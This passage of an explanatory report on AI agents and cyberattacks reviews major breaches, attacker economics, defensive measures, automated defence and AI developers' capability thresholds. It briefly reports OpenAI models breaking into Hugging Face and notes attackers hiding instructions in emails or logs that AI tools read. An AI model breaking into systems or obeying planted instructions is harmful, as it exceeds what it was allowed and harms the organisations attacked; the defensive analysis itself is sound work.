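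NotPetya followed on 27 June. The White House's *Statement from the Press Secretary* blamed the Russian military for the attack and called it "the most destructive and costly cyber-attack in history", with billions of dollars in damage. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged in Connection with Worldwide Deployment of Destructive* (2020) puts the losses of just three victims at nearly $1 billion. The shipping company Maersk lost another $300 million, according to Axios' *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian military operation* (2018).

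NotPetya entered networks by a new route and then spread through known weaknesses. The attackers compromised the maker of M.E.Doc, a Ukrainian accounting program, and used its update service to deliver the malware. Customers couldn't have closed that route with a patch, and installing updates is normally good practice. Once inside a network, NotPetya spread through stolen credentials and, on unpatched machines, through the flaw that WannaCry had used. CISA found that stolen credentials were the most effective way to spread in most cases.

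A single program could do enormous damage. NotPetya infected more than 40,000 machines at the drug company Merck, according to New Jersey Courts' *Merck & Co., Inc., et al. vs. ACE*, a summary of the company's dispute with its insurers. SecurityWeek's *Court Rules in Favor of Merck in $1.4 Billion Insurance Claim* reports that Merck said the malware reached about 10,000 of them within 90 seconds. The $1.4 billion is the amount Merck claimed, not an independent measure of its loss. It exceeds the Justice Department's total for three victims, one of them an unnamed American drug manufacturer, so the two figures may cover different losses.

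#### A zero-day in a file-transfer program

MOVEit Transfer is a program that organisations use to exchange files. According to the FBI and CISA's *#StopRansomware* (2023), a criminal gang called CL0P began exploiting a previously unknown flaw in the program on 27 May 2023 and stole data from the databases behind it. Even customers who had installed every available patch could have lost data.

Court settlements show only part of the cost. Law360's *IN RE* lists an April 2026 deal in which Bank of America and the accounting firm EY agreed to pay $2.5 million to nearly 200,000 people, and a separate $2.4 million deal by a Nebraska bank. The first deal comes to about $13 per person. At that rate, settlements would reach $1 billion only if the campaign had exposed nearly 80 million people.

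Settlements leave out the cost of investigating the theft, repairing systems and dealing with customers. They also arrive slowly. The U.S. District Court for the District of Massachusetts' *Memorandum of Law in Support of Plaintiff's Unopposed Motion for Preliminary Approval* (2026) asked a judge to approve one of the settlements in March 2026, almost three years after the attack. The true cost of the MOVEit attack could therefore be many times what these two settlements suggest.

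#### Two remote logins

In 2024, criminals attacked Change Healthcare, which handles claims and payments for American pharmacies, doctors and hospitals. Andrew Witty, chief executive of its parent company, UnitedHealth Group, told the Senate that they used compromised credentials to enter a remote-access portal that had no multifactor authentication. They then moved through the network "in more sophisticated ways" and deployed ransomware nine days after entering (*Testimony of Andrew Witty*, 2024).

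UnitedHealth already required multifactor authentication throughout the company, according to Roll Call's *Change Healthcare lacked safeguards even as it gave security advice* (2024), but nobody had applied the rule to this portal. The company paid a $22 million ransom, Southwick (2024) reports, and the breach may have affected one in three Americans, according to Bloomberg Government's *UnitedHealth Hack Put Data of One in Three Americans at Risk*.

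By late April, UnitedHealth had advanced more than $6.5 billion to healthcare providers in early payments and interest-free loans, which shows how much money the attack had stopped from reaching them. The advances were not a $6.5 billion loss, because the payments were for claims and the providers had to repay the loans.

The May 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline, which carries nearly half the fuel used on the US East Coast, also began with a remote login. Chief executive Joseph Blount told a June 2021 hearing of the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs that the attackers used an old connection the company hadn't meant to keep in use (*Threats to Critical Infrastructure*, 2022). Security tests had missed the connection, which required a password but no second proof of identity.

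Blount said the password was complicated, but that didn't help once someone had stolen it. An employee had apparently also used it on another website, according to Texas Food and Fuel Association's *Colonial CEO Says Poor Password Practices Led to Ransomware Attack*. Colonial paid a ransom of 75 bitcoins, then worth $4.4 million, and the Justice Department later recovered 63.7 of them. Much of the wider harm came from the shutdown, which lasted from Friday to the following Wednesday and led to shortages and panic buying. Colonial stopped the pipeline itself because it didn't know how far the attackers had got. A month later, investigators had still not confirmed any evidence that the attackers had reached the systems that operate the pipeline.

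#### What made these attacks expensive?

| Attack | Main weakness | What records show about the cost |
|---|---|---|
| WannaCry, 2017 | Windows flaw with a two-month-old patch | £92 million for the NHS alone |
| NotPetya, 2017 | Compromised software supplier, then stolen credentials and the same Windows flaw | Nearly $1 billion for three victims; billions overall |
| MOVEit, 2023 | Zero-day | Settlements of $2.5 million and $2.4 million; full cost unclear |
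| Change Healthcare, 2024 | Compromised credentials and no multifactor authentication | $22 million ransom; full cost unclear |
| Colonial Pipeline, 2021 | Stolen password and no multifactor authentication | $4.4 million ransom, mostly recovered; cost of the fuel shortage unclear |

In four of these cases, ordinary precautions would probably have prevented the attack or greatly reduced the damage. The cost figures measure things too different to be used to rank the attacks, and MOVEit's may be small only because losses spread across many organisations are hard to add up. Still, the cases show that attacks can be disastrous without a new exploit.

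The damage depended more on how many people relied on the victim than on how new the attack was. Change handled about 6% of all payments in the health system, and Colonial supplied fuel to more than 50 million people. An AI agent trying leaked passwords at thousands of companies could break into one like these without the agent's operator knowing how important the company was.

Five famous attacks aren't a random sample, though, and they leave out espionage, where zero-days probably matter more.

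### Why one new flaw can be worse than many old ones

Commodity weaknesses vary between organisations. One may have left a server open, another may have reused a password, and a third may have done neither. A zero-day in a program that they all use exposes all three at once, including the third, despite its better security.

If 1,000 hospitals each had an independent 1% chance per year of a serious breach through their own mistakes, they would average ten breaches a year, and more than 20 would be breached in the same year less than once in 500 years. If there were instead a 1% chance per year that attackers used a zero-day to breach all 1,000, the average would still be ten a year, but all 1,000 would be breached in the same year about once a century.

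A thousand breaches at once can do more than a thousand times the damage of one. During WannaCry, five of the infected NHS trusts with acute hospitals had to send patients to other emergency departments. Those departments were still working, some of them presumably because their hospitals had installed the patch. With a zero-day there would have been no patch, and they might have had to turn patients away too. Incident-response firms, spare equipment and emergency funds could also run out.

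According to the FBI and CISA, before the CL0P gang attacked MOVEit, it had used zero-days against two other file-transfer products, one in 2020 and 2021 and the other in 2023. Many organisations keep sensitive files in these programs, which can often be reached from the internet, so the gang could reuse one exploit against many victims.

AI agents could make such campaigns worse even if they never discovered a flaw themselves. A gang with a zero-day has limited time before someone notices the attacks and the maker releases a fix. The gang could use agents to search thousands of networks in parallel for valuable data during that time, instead of returning to a few victims later.

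But a flaw in a widely used program may not harm every organisation that runs it. Some won't have connected the program to the internet, and others will keep little of value in it. The attackers may also lack the staff to extort thousands of victims at once. The hospital example is therefore an extreme case, in which every exposed organisation suffers a breach.

### Why criminals usually prefer the cheap route

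Most internet users escape serious harm each year, although many have poor security. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (Florêncio and Herley, 2011) explains this through the attacker's economics. Someone attacking millions of people has to make a profit across all of them, so whether the attack is worthwhile depends on the total effort their defences demand. The usual "weakest-link" analysis instead assumes that an attacker will find and use the worst gap in each person's defences.

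Their example is a bank account that a thief can open by knowing the name of the owner's dog. The trick might work on a few accounts. But learning the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than the information is worth, so a thief who tried it at that scale would go bankrupt even though some of the targets are profitable.

Put as a formula, an attack is worth attempting when

*p* × *g* > *c*,

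where *p* is the chance that it succeeds, *g* is the attacker's gain if it does, and *c* is the cost of an attempt. Suppose a small shop would yield $2,000, and an attempt works 5% of the time. The expected gain is $100. A human criminal whose time costs $300 per attempt would leave the shop alone, but an agent that costs $10 would make $90 on average. At the same success rate, the smallest gain worth pursuing falls from $6,000 to $200.

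The best reason to expect agents to increase harm through commodity weaknesses is that they can cheaply do much of the work that criminals have had to do by hand. *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, also by Herley, separates attacks that cost about the same however many people they hit from attacks that require work on each victim. Criminals who do that work by hand reach far fewer people, so they need victims of above-average value, which explained why so many people were safe in 2011. Agents make less valuable victims worth attacking, which suggests that more small businesses will become targets.

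Commodity weaknesses suit this kind of crime because an agent can check for them quickly. *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* (Herley, 2016) argues that criminals who attack at scale need either a way to keep costs low as they add targets or an efficient way to find viable ones. An agent can help with both by checking many companies for open servers and leaked passwords, then spending more time only on the companies where it finds them.

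Breaking in is only part of the expense, however. Someone still has to negotiate a ransom or sell the stolen data, and then move the money without getting caught. If that costs $1,000 per victim, attacking a small shop that would yield $500 loses money no matter how cheap the agent is.

Victims can also lose far more than criminals gain. No NHS organisation paid WannaCry's ransom, according to the National Audit Office, but the attack still cost the health service an estimated £92 million. A barely profitable attack can therefore do serious damage, and cheap agents make more such attacks possible.

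A zero-day can be the cheaper option. An exploit that costs $1 million to develop but works against 1,000 companies costs $1,000 per company. That may be less than a criminal would spend getting into each one by other means, which could help explain why CL0P kept using zero-days. Some attackers also don't need to make a profit. NotPetya looked like ransomware, but CISA concluded that victims probably couldn't have recovered their files even if they had paid.

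### Would attackers switch routes?

Better basic security could drive some criminals out of business. *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* (Herley, 2012) shows that as viable victims become rarer, the fraction of them that criminals can profitably attack falls sharply. Attackers waste more effort on people who yield nothing, so some vulnerable people become safe because they are hard to find. Agents weaken this protection if they reduce the effort of checking each target.

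Other attackers would change methods or victims. NotPetya could automatically switch to spreading with stolen credentials where the patch blocked its exploits (Microsoft, 2017). The firewall attacker described by Amazon moved on to easier targets when defences kept them out. In Google's cloud, attackers' shift from weak credentials to software flaws may also be a response to better-protected logins.

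Attackers may be slow to switch to new exploits because these require an upfront investment. *The Work‐Averse Cyberattacker Model* (Allodi, Massacci and Williams, 2021) describes an attacker who weighs that investment over time. In the model, large fixed development costs lead attackers to delay new exploits, contrary to the common assumption that attackers might use every available flaw.

An invented example shows what could end the delay. A criminal has an old exploit that works on 2,000 of 10,000 websites and earns $50 from each, for a profit of $100,000. A new exploit would work on 5,000 of the sites and bring in $250,000, but it would cost $200,000 to develop, leaving a profit of $50,000.

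| Situation | Profit from the old exploit | Profit from the new exploit | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| At first | $100,000 | $50,000 | Old |
| Patching leaves only 500 sites open to the old exploit | $25,000 | $50,000 | New |
| No extra patching, but AI halves the cost of development | $100,000 | $150,000 | New |

In the second row, patching halves the criminal's best possible profit but raises the number of victims from 2,000 to 5,000. This possible side effect of better security is not a reason to leave old flaws open. Many criminals couldn't raise $200,000 or build the exploit, so patching would stop them altogether. If AI makes development cheap enough, criminals will switch to new exploits whether or not anyone patches.

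Some evidence suggests that attackers are already changing their behaviour because exploits have become easier to make. In Google's 2026 figures, attacks on newly disclosed flaws grew faster than zero-day attacks, which may mean that attackers are moving first to the new exploits that are easiest to make. The figures don't show attackers giving up stolen passwords, and an attacker with AI agents can use both passwords and exploits.

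CL0P's history gives reason to doubt that attackers will switch completely from one route to the other. It was already using zero-days in 2020 and 2021, before AI could have made them easier to obtain. In May 2021, other criminals shut down Colonial's pipeline with a stolen password.

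## What should organisations protect first?

Most organisations should start by finding everything they have connected to the internet and disconnecting whatever doesn't need to be online. That helps against commodity weaknesses, newly patched flaws and zero-days, so it makes sense whichever attackers turn to next. Among the remaining measures, multifactor authentication has the strongest evidence. But the main studies of these defences predate the attacks of autumn 2026, and none tested a defence against AI agents.

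### What each view implies

If commodity weaknesses do most of the harm, an organisation first needs a complete list of its systems, because it can't add a login to a server it has forgotten. It should then require logins with multifactor authentication and search its files and code for passwords and keys. It should replace any leaked password as well as delete it, because agents may still find old copies. Zorz (2026), in *ARTEX, Cairn and friends*, reports that it is practical for agents to search the saved history of a code repository and even archived copies of a website.

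If newly patched flaws matter most, organisations should prioritise patching quickly. They should let software update automatically wherever a bad update would do little harm, and replace products whose makers no longer issue fixes. According to KBY Technologies' summary, the NCSC advised on 1 December that organisations patch within hours. Where that isn't feasible, CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) suggests removing the system or protecting it in some other way. Faster patching can make up for faster exploits. In the earlier model of exposure, moving an exploit's arrival from day 30 to day 1 added fewer exposed days per system than halving the patch time removed.

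If zero-days matter most, an organisation has to assume that someone will get in. It should limit what one compromised machine can reach, watch for unusual behaviour and keep backups that an intruder can't alter. Backups let a ransomware victim restore its files, but they wouldn't have helped MOVEit's users, whose data the thieves copied. A backup service can also put its customers at risk. The FBI's alert of 13 November, reprinted in Hays Post's *FBI warning* (2026), describes a compromise affecting ConnectWise Cloud Backup customers that led to attempted sign-ins at more than 2,250 connected customer accounts. Backups therefore need credentials that don't work anywhere else.

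The table rates each measure by how it works, not by any measured effect.

| Measure | Commodity weaknesses | Newly patched flaws | Zero-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disconnect systems that don't need to be on the internet | Prevents direct entry | Prevents direct entry | Prevents direct entry |
| Require logins with multifactor authentication | Stops most use of stolen passwords | Helps if the flaw is behind the login | Helps if the flaw is behind the login |
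| Replace leaked passwords and keys | Prevents their use | Leaves less for an intruder to find | Leaves less for an intruder to find |
| Update automatically | Closes old flaws | Closes the flaw early | No help until a fix exists |
| Retire unsupported products | Removes flaws that will never get a fix | Little help, since these products get no new fixes | Removes some likely targets |
| Separate networks and limit privileges | Limits damage | Limits damage | Limits damage |
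| Detect and contain unusual activity | Limits damage | Limits damage | Limits damage |
| Keep separate, tested backups | Helps recovery, but not after data theft | Same | Same |

Most of the measures help with more than one group of weaknesses, so the dispute over which weaknesses matter most affects a sensible plan less than it might seem. The dispute matters most for decisions about updates, because a company that spent its whole budget on faster patching would still be open to leaked passwords and zero-days.

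### Why less exposure and more separation help against everything

In all five versions of the retailer's breach described earlier, the agent first reached a test server over the internet. Switching that server off would have stopped all five, whether the agent got in through a missing login or a flaw that nobody knew about. Blocking the test server from connecting to the customer database would have helped at the next step, because the agent could not have used the password in the forgotten file from that server.

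The number of exposed systems matters more when attackers can examine all of them. Suppose that each of *m* systems has an independent chance *p* of containing a weakness that an attacker finds and can use. The chance of at least one way in is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*m*.

If a company has 100 systems and each has a 1% chance of giving attackers a way in, the chance that at least one does is 63%. Cutting the number to 20 lowers it to 18%. If agents search so thoroughly that the chance for each system rises to 5%, the company with 20 systems is back at 64%, while the company with 100 is almost certain to have a way in. The real benefit of cutting may be larger, because the easiest systems to remove include old and forgotten ones, which are more likely to be weak.

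According to the FBI's November alert, ARTEX excels at finding weaknesses in systems that get less attention than a company's main products, including supplier portals, old services and the servers behind mobile apps. That is a reason to protect these systems first. Zorz reports that Florian Roth of the security company Nextron Systems argues that obscurity no longer protects anyone, because cheap agents can examine every organisation closely. Roth recommends "defensive minimalism", which means limiting what attackers can reach to what people need to do their jobs.

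Some systems have to be exposed to the internet. Organisations used MOVEit to exchange files with outsiders, and a shop has to let customers reach its website. Disconnecting systems also doesn't stop an employee from giving a password to a caller, or protect against a software update that attackers have tampered with, like the one that delivered NotPetya.

Separation has limits too. It didn't protect AISI's Zero Energy range, which had nobody to respond to the attack. Separation mainly helps by slowing an intruder down, so it is much more useful to an organisation that also has someone watching for attacks.

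The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), published on 5 December, advises organisations to first remove weaknesses on the paths to their critical systems, instead of simply working down a list sorted by severity. (The FBI now calls artificial intelligence "super intelligence" because of an executive order, as Skinner explains in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (2026).) The FBI gives this advice because agents rapidly chain together several minor misconfigurations to gain administrative control. Suppose the retailer has 200 problems rated "medium", and three of them together lead to the customer database. A severity list ranks those three no higher than the other 197, but fixing any one of the three breaks the chain.

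### How good is the evidence that these measures work?

Multifactor authentication has the most impressive figures. In *How effective is multifactor authentication at deterring cyberattacks?*, Meyer, Burt and colleagues (2023) studied a large set of accounts with suspicious activity on Azure Active Directory, Microsoft's login service for businesses. They combined manual account reviews with a statistical technique for estimating totals from partial counts. Multifactor authentication reduced the risk of compromise by 99.22% overall, and by 98.56% for accounts whose credentials had leaked. For every 1,000 accounts that attackers took over without multifactor authentication, they would have taken over about 8 in a comparable group with it, or about 14 if the credentials had leaked.

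The researchers did not assign the protection at random, so companies that switch it on may also be more careful in other ways. That difference is unlikely to explain a reduction of this size. All the authors worked for Microsoft, which sells the login service and makes one of the authentication apps they found safer than text-message codes.

The study also measured the safety of individual accounts, but an organisation's safety depends on whether it has protected every account. At Change Healthcare, criminals got in through a single portal that lacked multifactor authentication. Programs also have credentials, which they use without a person present to confirm a login. The FBI reports that attackers are hijacking these machine credentials, and recommends replacing permanent ones with tokens that expire quickly and allow only specific tasks. A token that expires after an hour is useless to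 someone who finds it a month later, but an agent that tries credentials as soon as it finds them could still use it.

#### Insurance claims in Britain

Cyber Essentials, a British government scheme, certifies that an organisation has basic protections such as secure settings, controlled access and prompt updates. The NCSC reports that certified organisations are 92% less likely to make a cyber insurance claim than uncertified ones. CyberSmart's *Key takeaways from the Cyber Essentials impact evaluation report* (2024) cites an earlier figure of 80% from the NCSC's 2023 annual review, which compared certified organisations with uncertified ones that had the same insurance policy.

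These figures are useful because an insurance claim usually means that something costly happened, whereas most statistics on security settings only measure opportunities for attackers. But organisations that seek certification were probably already more careful, so certification may explain only part of the difference. Claims data also leave out thefts that nobody noticed. Several of the sources also have an interest in the result. The 92% figure comes from the company that provides the free insurance bundled with certification, the NCSC promotes the scheme, and CyberSmart sells certification.

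The UK government also commissioned an evaluation, *Cyber Essentials scheme*, which concludes that the scheme protects organisations of all sizes, including large ones that also use other standards. CyberSmart reports that 80% of those surveyed agreed that certification can reduce the cost of a common, unsophisticated attack. This is much weaker evidence than the claims data, because the survey records opinions about attacks that may never have happened.

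#### Patching what attackers already use

The case for patching according to the KEV catalogue rests more on logic than on measured results. Attackers have used only about 1.5% of known flaws, so an organisation that fixes those first can remove much of the danger with a fraction of the work. In 2021 CISA ordered US federal agencies to patch the flaws in the catalogue by set deadlines. Under an updated directive issued in June 2026, agencies must consider whether the system is exposed, whether the flaw is in the catalogue, whether attackers can automate the exploit, and how much control it would give them (CISA, 2026). They may fix less risky flaws later. CISA's announcement gives no estimate of how many breaches either directive has prevented.

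A flaw enters a catalogue of exploited flaws only after attackers have used it. If AI lets attackers exploit a flaw within a day of its patch being released, an organisation that waits for the listing may already have an intruder. The 2026 directive partly allows for this by taking into account whether attackers can automate an exploit and, in some cases, requiring agencies to check whether anyone got in before they installed the patch.

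#### What if agents attack more often?

None of these figures comes from attacks by agents, so it helps to calculate how much attacks would have to increase to offset a measure's protection. Suppose the measure prevents a share *e* of break-ins and the number of attacks rises *k*-fold, with each attack as likely to succeed as before. As long as break-ins remain rare, a protected organisation's risk is then about *k* × (1 − *e*) times the risk an unprotected one faced before the rise. The two risks are equal when *k* = 1 / (1 − *e*).

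| Evidence | Reported reduction | Rise in attacks that would cancel it |
|---|---|---|
| Multifactor authentication, all accounts | 99.22% | 128-fold |
| Multifactor authentication, leaked credentials | 98.56% | 69-fold |
| Cyber Essentials, later claims figure | 92% | 12.5-fold |
| Cyber Essentials, earlier claims figure | 80% | 5-fold |

Even at those levels, the protection would be worth having, because an unprotected organisation would be 5 to 128 times worse off than before. It is harder to tell whether agents succeed more often per attack. An agent that checks every login in a company is more likely to find the one without multifactor authentication than a person who checks ten, but studies from before 2025 can't show how much more likely.

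Ordinary limits and connection checks kept an agent out of Perplexity, while both Astra models compromised a carefully secured but unattended network. Neither case shows the effect of any single measure. The NCSC's view that good practice could prevent "nearly everything" it had seen is a judgement by people who handled the incidents. They knew which weakness an agent had used, but not what it would have tried next if that weakness had been missing.

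### What the agencies advise, and who sells the remedy

CISA, the NCSC and the FBI largely agree on what to do, and all three advise organisations to expose less to the internet. The British advice also covers patching faster, dealing with old systems, strengthening access controls and preparing for incidents, and the NI Cyber Security Centre's *How Frontier AI Is Changing Cybersecurity* condenses it into five urgent steps. CISA's list is similar but adds separating networks and storing activity logs where an intruder can't tamper with them. Protecting the logs would help with intrusions like BRICKSTORM only if organisations also kept them for longer than the usual 90 days.

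Their agreement does not amount to four or five independent findings, because Canada's cybersecurity agency contributed to CISA's alert, which refers readers to the NCSC's post, the FBI's November alert and Google's guidance.

CISA also overstates its case when it writes that frameworks such as ARTEX and Cairn "do not change" attackers' methods or the vulnerabilities they target. According to Amazon, Cairn's agents found the zero-day in MONAI Label in September. CISA's statement fairly describes most known incidents but understates what the frameworks can do. Its advice is sounder, since limiting access to the MONAI Label server from the internet would have kept those agents from reaching the flaw.

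The agencies differ most over how an organisation should react during an attack. CISA wants organisations to name people who can carry out containment steps that managers have already approved and tested. The FBI wants the main steps, such as cancelling stolen credentials and isolating affected machines, to happen automatically, with staff reviewing them afterwards.

In October, Google and Mandiant published guidance on resisting and recovering from these frameworks. They have seen many intrusions first-hand, and the problems Google highlights, such as weak passwords and excessive privileges, match those on the government lists. On the same page, they invite readers to contact Mandiant for its paid services, so the advice is most trustworthy where agencies with nothing to sell recommend the same thing.

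Commercial interests are also common in news coverage. Most of the experts quoted in *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks* (Zurier, 2026) work for security companies. Darren Guccione, for example, warns against treating AI tools as a cure for AI attacks and recommends making identity "the primary perimeter". He runs Keeper Security, which sells password and access management. Good evidence still supports his recommendation. Much of what the agencies recommend, such as switching off unused servers or removing former employees' accounts, needs no new product.

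### Why hasn't "do the basics" worked?

Officials have given this advice for years, and many organisations still don't follow it. The Record's *Trickle-down cyber economics* reports that, a decade after Cyber Essentials began, just over 31,000 of more than 5 million eligible British organisations, about 0.6%, held a certificate. Cyberattacks in the country were at record highs. A sceptic could fairly doubt that repeating the advice will help.

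The low uptake is a failure of persuasion, and it is weak evidence of whether the protections work for those who adopt them. Some organisations may also have the protections without the certificate. But if the reasons for inaction remain, agents will keep finding the same weaknesses even if the advice is good.

Cost is one reason organisations may not monitor alerts overnight. Round-the-clock monitoring takes 168 hours a week, which requires more than four full-time employees before allowing for holidays and sickness. Zurier quotes Louis Eichenbaum of the security company ColorTokens as saying that a rural hospital or water utility may have a handful of IT staff and nobody watching overnight. Eichenbaum and Harry Thomas of Frenos, another security company, both want the US government to fund monitoring that small operators can share. Their companies might gain from this, but shared monitoring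 would still make sense because one night shift can watch many quiet networks.

Skipping the basics has also often been a reasonable gamble. Suppose that a protection costs $5,000 a year and prevents 90% of breaches that would cost $100,000 each. It pays for itself only if the yearly chance of a breach is above

5,000 / (0.9 × 100,000) ≈ 5.6%.

A small firm with a 2% chance of a damaging attack would lose money by buying the protection. If agents raise that chance to 8%, the same purchase becomes worthwhile, so more firms may follow old security advice. Even then, a firm may count only its own losses, although patients and customers also suffer when a company like Change Healthcare stops working.

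**Old systems** are harder to protect because their owners often can't follow the advice. BCS's *Securing the age of AI* points out that utilities, transport and healthcare rely widely on industrial control systems whose designers didn't have security in mind. Replacing a working controller in a water plant could cost far more than updating an office computer, and an update might interrupt the supply. Separating such a system from the internet and the office network is usually the most practical protection. NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) argues that buying "tech on the cheap" has left long-standing weaknesses for AI to uncover, and calls for urgent investment.

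**Unsafe defaults** leave each user to fix a problem that the maker could fix once. MONAI Label comes with its login switched off, so every research team that installs it has to know about the setting and change it. If 1,000 teams install a program like this and 95% of them switch the login on, 50 servers are still open, and an agent can look for all 50. The maker could protect nearly all of them by switching the login on before release, though a few teams would deliberately turn it off again for convenience.

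Software makers therefore deserve more of the responsibility than the advice to "do the basics" suggests. A customer can't repair a flaw in someone else's program, or install a fix that the maker hasn't released. Stronger security defaults do create problems for makers, including more support calls and more trouble for users who want to try a product quickly. A maker has little reason to accept those problems if its customers bear the losses from breaches, unless buyers or the law demand it.

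An order to patch doesn't guarantee compliance. SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk* notes that CISA's 2021 directive set patching deadlines but didn't penalise agencies that missed them.

### How far can defenders automate?

AI agents can attack faster than people can respond. The FBI's November alert mentions intrusions with ARTEX that took under three hours from the choice of a target to privileged access. The activity is noisy enough to set off alarms, but Roth says that an alert can arrive in seconds while the decision to take an important system offline "can still take an hour". The obvious answer is to have AI agents defend the network as well.

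Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, thinks defenders can't do this as freely as attackers. The NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* (2026) opens with security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that attackers face technical problems while defenders face political ones.

Martin reports the argument that an attacker's agent gets a clear signal when it succeeds, because the exploit works or the malware makes contact. Automated systems are good at pursuing goals like that. A defender's agent has no such signal, since a quiet network could mean that the defence worked or that nobody attacked. It also acts on the systems it is trying to protect. Someone therefore has to weigh each action and answer for it, because blocking the wrong connection could shut down part of the business, which a board might see as little different from an attack.

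The argument is convincing for drastic actions but weaker for small ones. Let *q* be the chance that an alert is real, *L* the loss that acting at once would prevent, and *D* the cost of acting on a false alarm. Acting automatically makes sense when

*q* × *L* > (1 − *q*) × *D*.

Suppose that 20% of alerts are real and that responding quickly to a real one saves $500,000. Quick responses then save an average of $100,000 per alert. If the response locks one employee's account and a mistake costs $200 in lost work, mistakes cost an average of $160 per alert, so the system should act immediately. If the response stops a production line and a mistake costs $300,000, the average rises to $240,000, so a person should check the alert first.

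Chismon's own test for automation supports the same conclusion. Its criteria are how far an action reaches, what impact it has, how critical the system is, how predictable the result is and whether staff can reverse it. Cancelling one stolen password, as the FBI recommends, usually does well on all five, while isolating a hospital's records system does badly. The FBI's advice is therefore closer to the NCSC's than it first appears, although it could do harm if an organisation applied it to every machine.

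Automatic containment can use a fixed rule instead of a language model, such as one that locks any account making thousands of requests in a minute. Fixed rules are useful because attackers can hide instructions in text that an AI tool will read, such as an email or a customer's support request. The FBI wants human approval before any internal system that reads untrusted outside material changes records or settings. A defensive agent that reads activity logs could also encounter hidden instructions, since an attacker controls some of what the logs contain.

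AI carries less risk when it only finds problems and people make the changes. Chismon suggests starting with tasks such as summarising reports of new threats for human analysts. The FBI recommends automated testing to find routes to higher privileges before an attacker does. AISI staff did much the same on their own research platform. Testing can still disrupt a fragile system, but the team can choose when to run it and what to leave out. AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, written with the NCSC, also covers using AI to secure systems and detect threats.

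NCSC's *Cyber Shield* (2026) describes a more ambitious British government programme to build agents for detection, analysis and response. According to Martin, the agents are meant to find and fix weaknesses across government networks and critical infrastructure. But Chismon considers making autonomous defensive actions safe an unsolved problem. Organisations can't wait for a solution, Chismon says, and should keep improving their security "the traditional way".

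Much of a small operator's preparation for a fast attack is work that no AI agent can do alone. Thomas describes an employee at a water utility who gets an alert at 2 a.m. and has to work out what to disconnect without cutting off the water. The utility can decide this months earlier by testing which connections it can safely cut and authorising the person on duty to cut them.

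## Which route do AI developers' safety rules guard against?

AI developers reserve their strictest rules for models that can find unknown flaws or attack well-defended targets by themselves. Some rules also cover the automation of ordinary attacks, but a criminal looking for exposed servers can use a cheap open model that no developer controls. Restricting the strongest models therefore does more to prevent new kinds of attack than attacks on common weaknesses, and the benefit lasts only until open models become as capable.

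### What a threshold does

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer promises stronger safeguards. The developer tests each new model and withholds any that reaches the threshold until those safeguards are ready. Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, worked this way. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the policy matched levels of ability to required protections, and that Anthropic committed to pause if it couldn't provide them in time.

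Thresholds depend on what a model can do, not on how people use it. If 10,000 criminals used the same model to look for servers that don't require a login, its rating wouldn't change. Developers have to deal with that kind of misuse by monitoring accounts and banning offenders.

### OpenAI's two levels

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two cybersecurity thresholds, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it removes a bottleneck that now keeps attackers from working on a larger scale. OpenAI gives two examples: a model that can automate an entire attack on a "reasonably hardened" target, and one that can automatically find and exploit flaws of practical use in real attacks.

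A model reaches Critical if it can either develop working zero-day exploits of every severity for many well-protected critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out a new attack strategy against hardened targets given only a general goal.

OpenAI's High threshold mainly covers growth in "the volume of existing cyberattacks", and OpenAI requires safeguards before releasing a model that reaches it. The Critical threshold mainly covers novel operations. OpenAI considers these the most serious threat, so it requires safeguards during development as well.

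Suppose an agent finds 10,000 servers without logins and copies their data. This is far from Critical, because the agent has found no zero-day and the servers weren't hardened. It could count as High, because the two examples in the definition aren't exhaustive and the agent has removed a real bottleneck, the labour of checking each server. But OpenAI later described High more narrowly, as the ability to develop zero-day exploits against well-defended systems or to give meaningful help with complex, stealthy intrusions, and the agent has done neither.

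OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to comply with Californian and European rules, has three tiers. Tier 1, the lowest, covers help with attacks that use known methods, even if a campaign affects several organisations. Tier 2 resembles High, though its examples combine scaling up existing attacks with "technical novelty" in finding and exploiting flaws. Tier 3 repeats the definition of Critical.

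#### How much harm counts?

OpenAI designed both documents to prevent catastrophes. The *Preparedness Framework* defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. NotPetya, which did billions of dollars in damage, would fall far short of that threshold. At the $200,000 per breach assumed in an earlier example, attackers would need a million breaches through commodity weaknesses to do $200 billion in damage.

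The *Frontier Governance Framework* sets a lower threshold of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses, but the harm must come from a single incident. NotPetya would qualify. Five thousand separate breaches costing $200,000 each would total $1 billion, but they would qualify only if OpenAI treated the whole campaign as one incident.

These definitions can include familiar attacks. OpenAI counts a harm as new if AI makes it possible at a new scale or cost, and says its safeguards also address many lesser harms. But harm that builds up through thousands of small thefts fits the definitions poorly.

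#### Has the rewrite changed the thresholds?

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it would rewrite the *Preparedness Framework*. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that most of the text dates from December 2023, and that OpenAI decided to rewrite it because its models had broken into Hugging Face and its upcoming model Astra appeared to be nearing Critical. The changes planned in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) mostly concern how the company monitors, aligns and contains its models. The announcement doesn't mention new cyber thresholds.

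Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) applied the same two conditions for Critical to Astra as before, so the 2025 definitions are still the best guide to OpenAI's thresholds. Astra was the first model to meet them. In expert-led tests, it found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and built working exploits for them.

OpenAI can still release a model with a Critical rating. Its own leadership makes that decision, with oversight from a committee of its board. Under the 2025 text, OpenAI had to halt development until it had specified good enough safeguards. The company delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks, then decided that its protections were sufficient. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced a broad release on 3 September.

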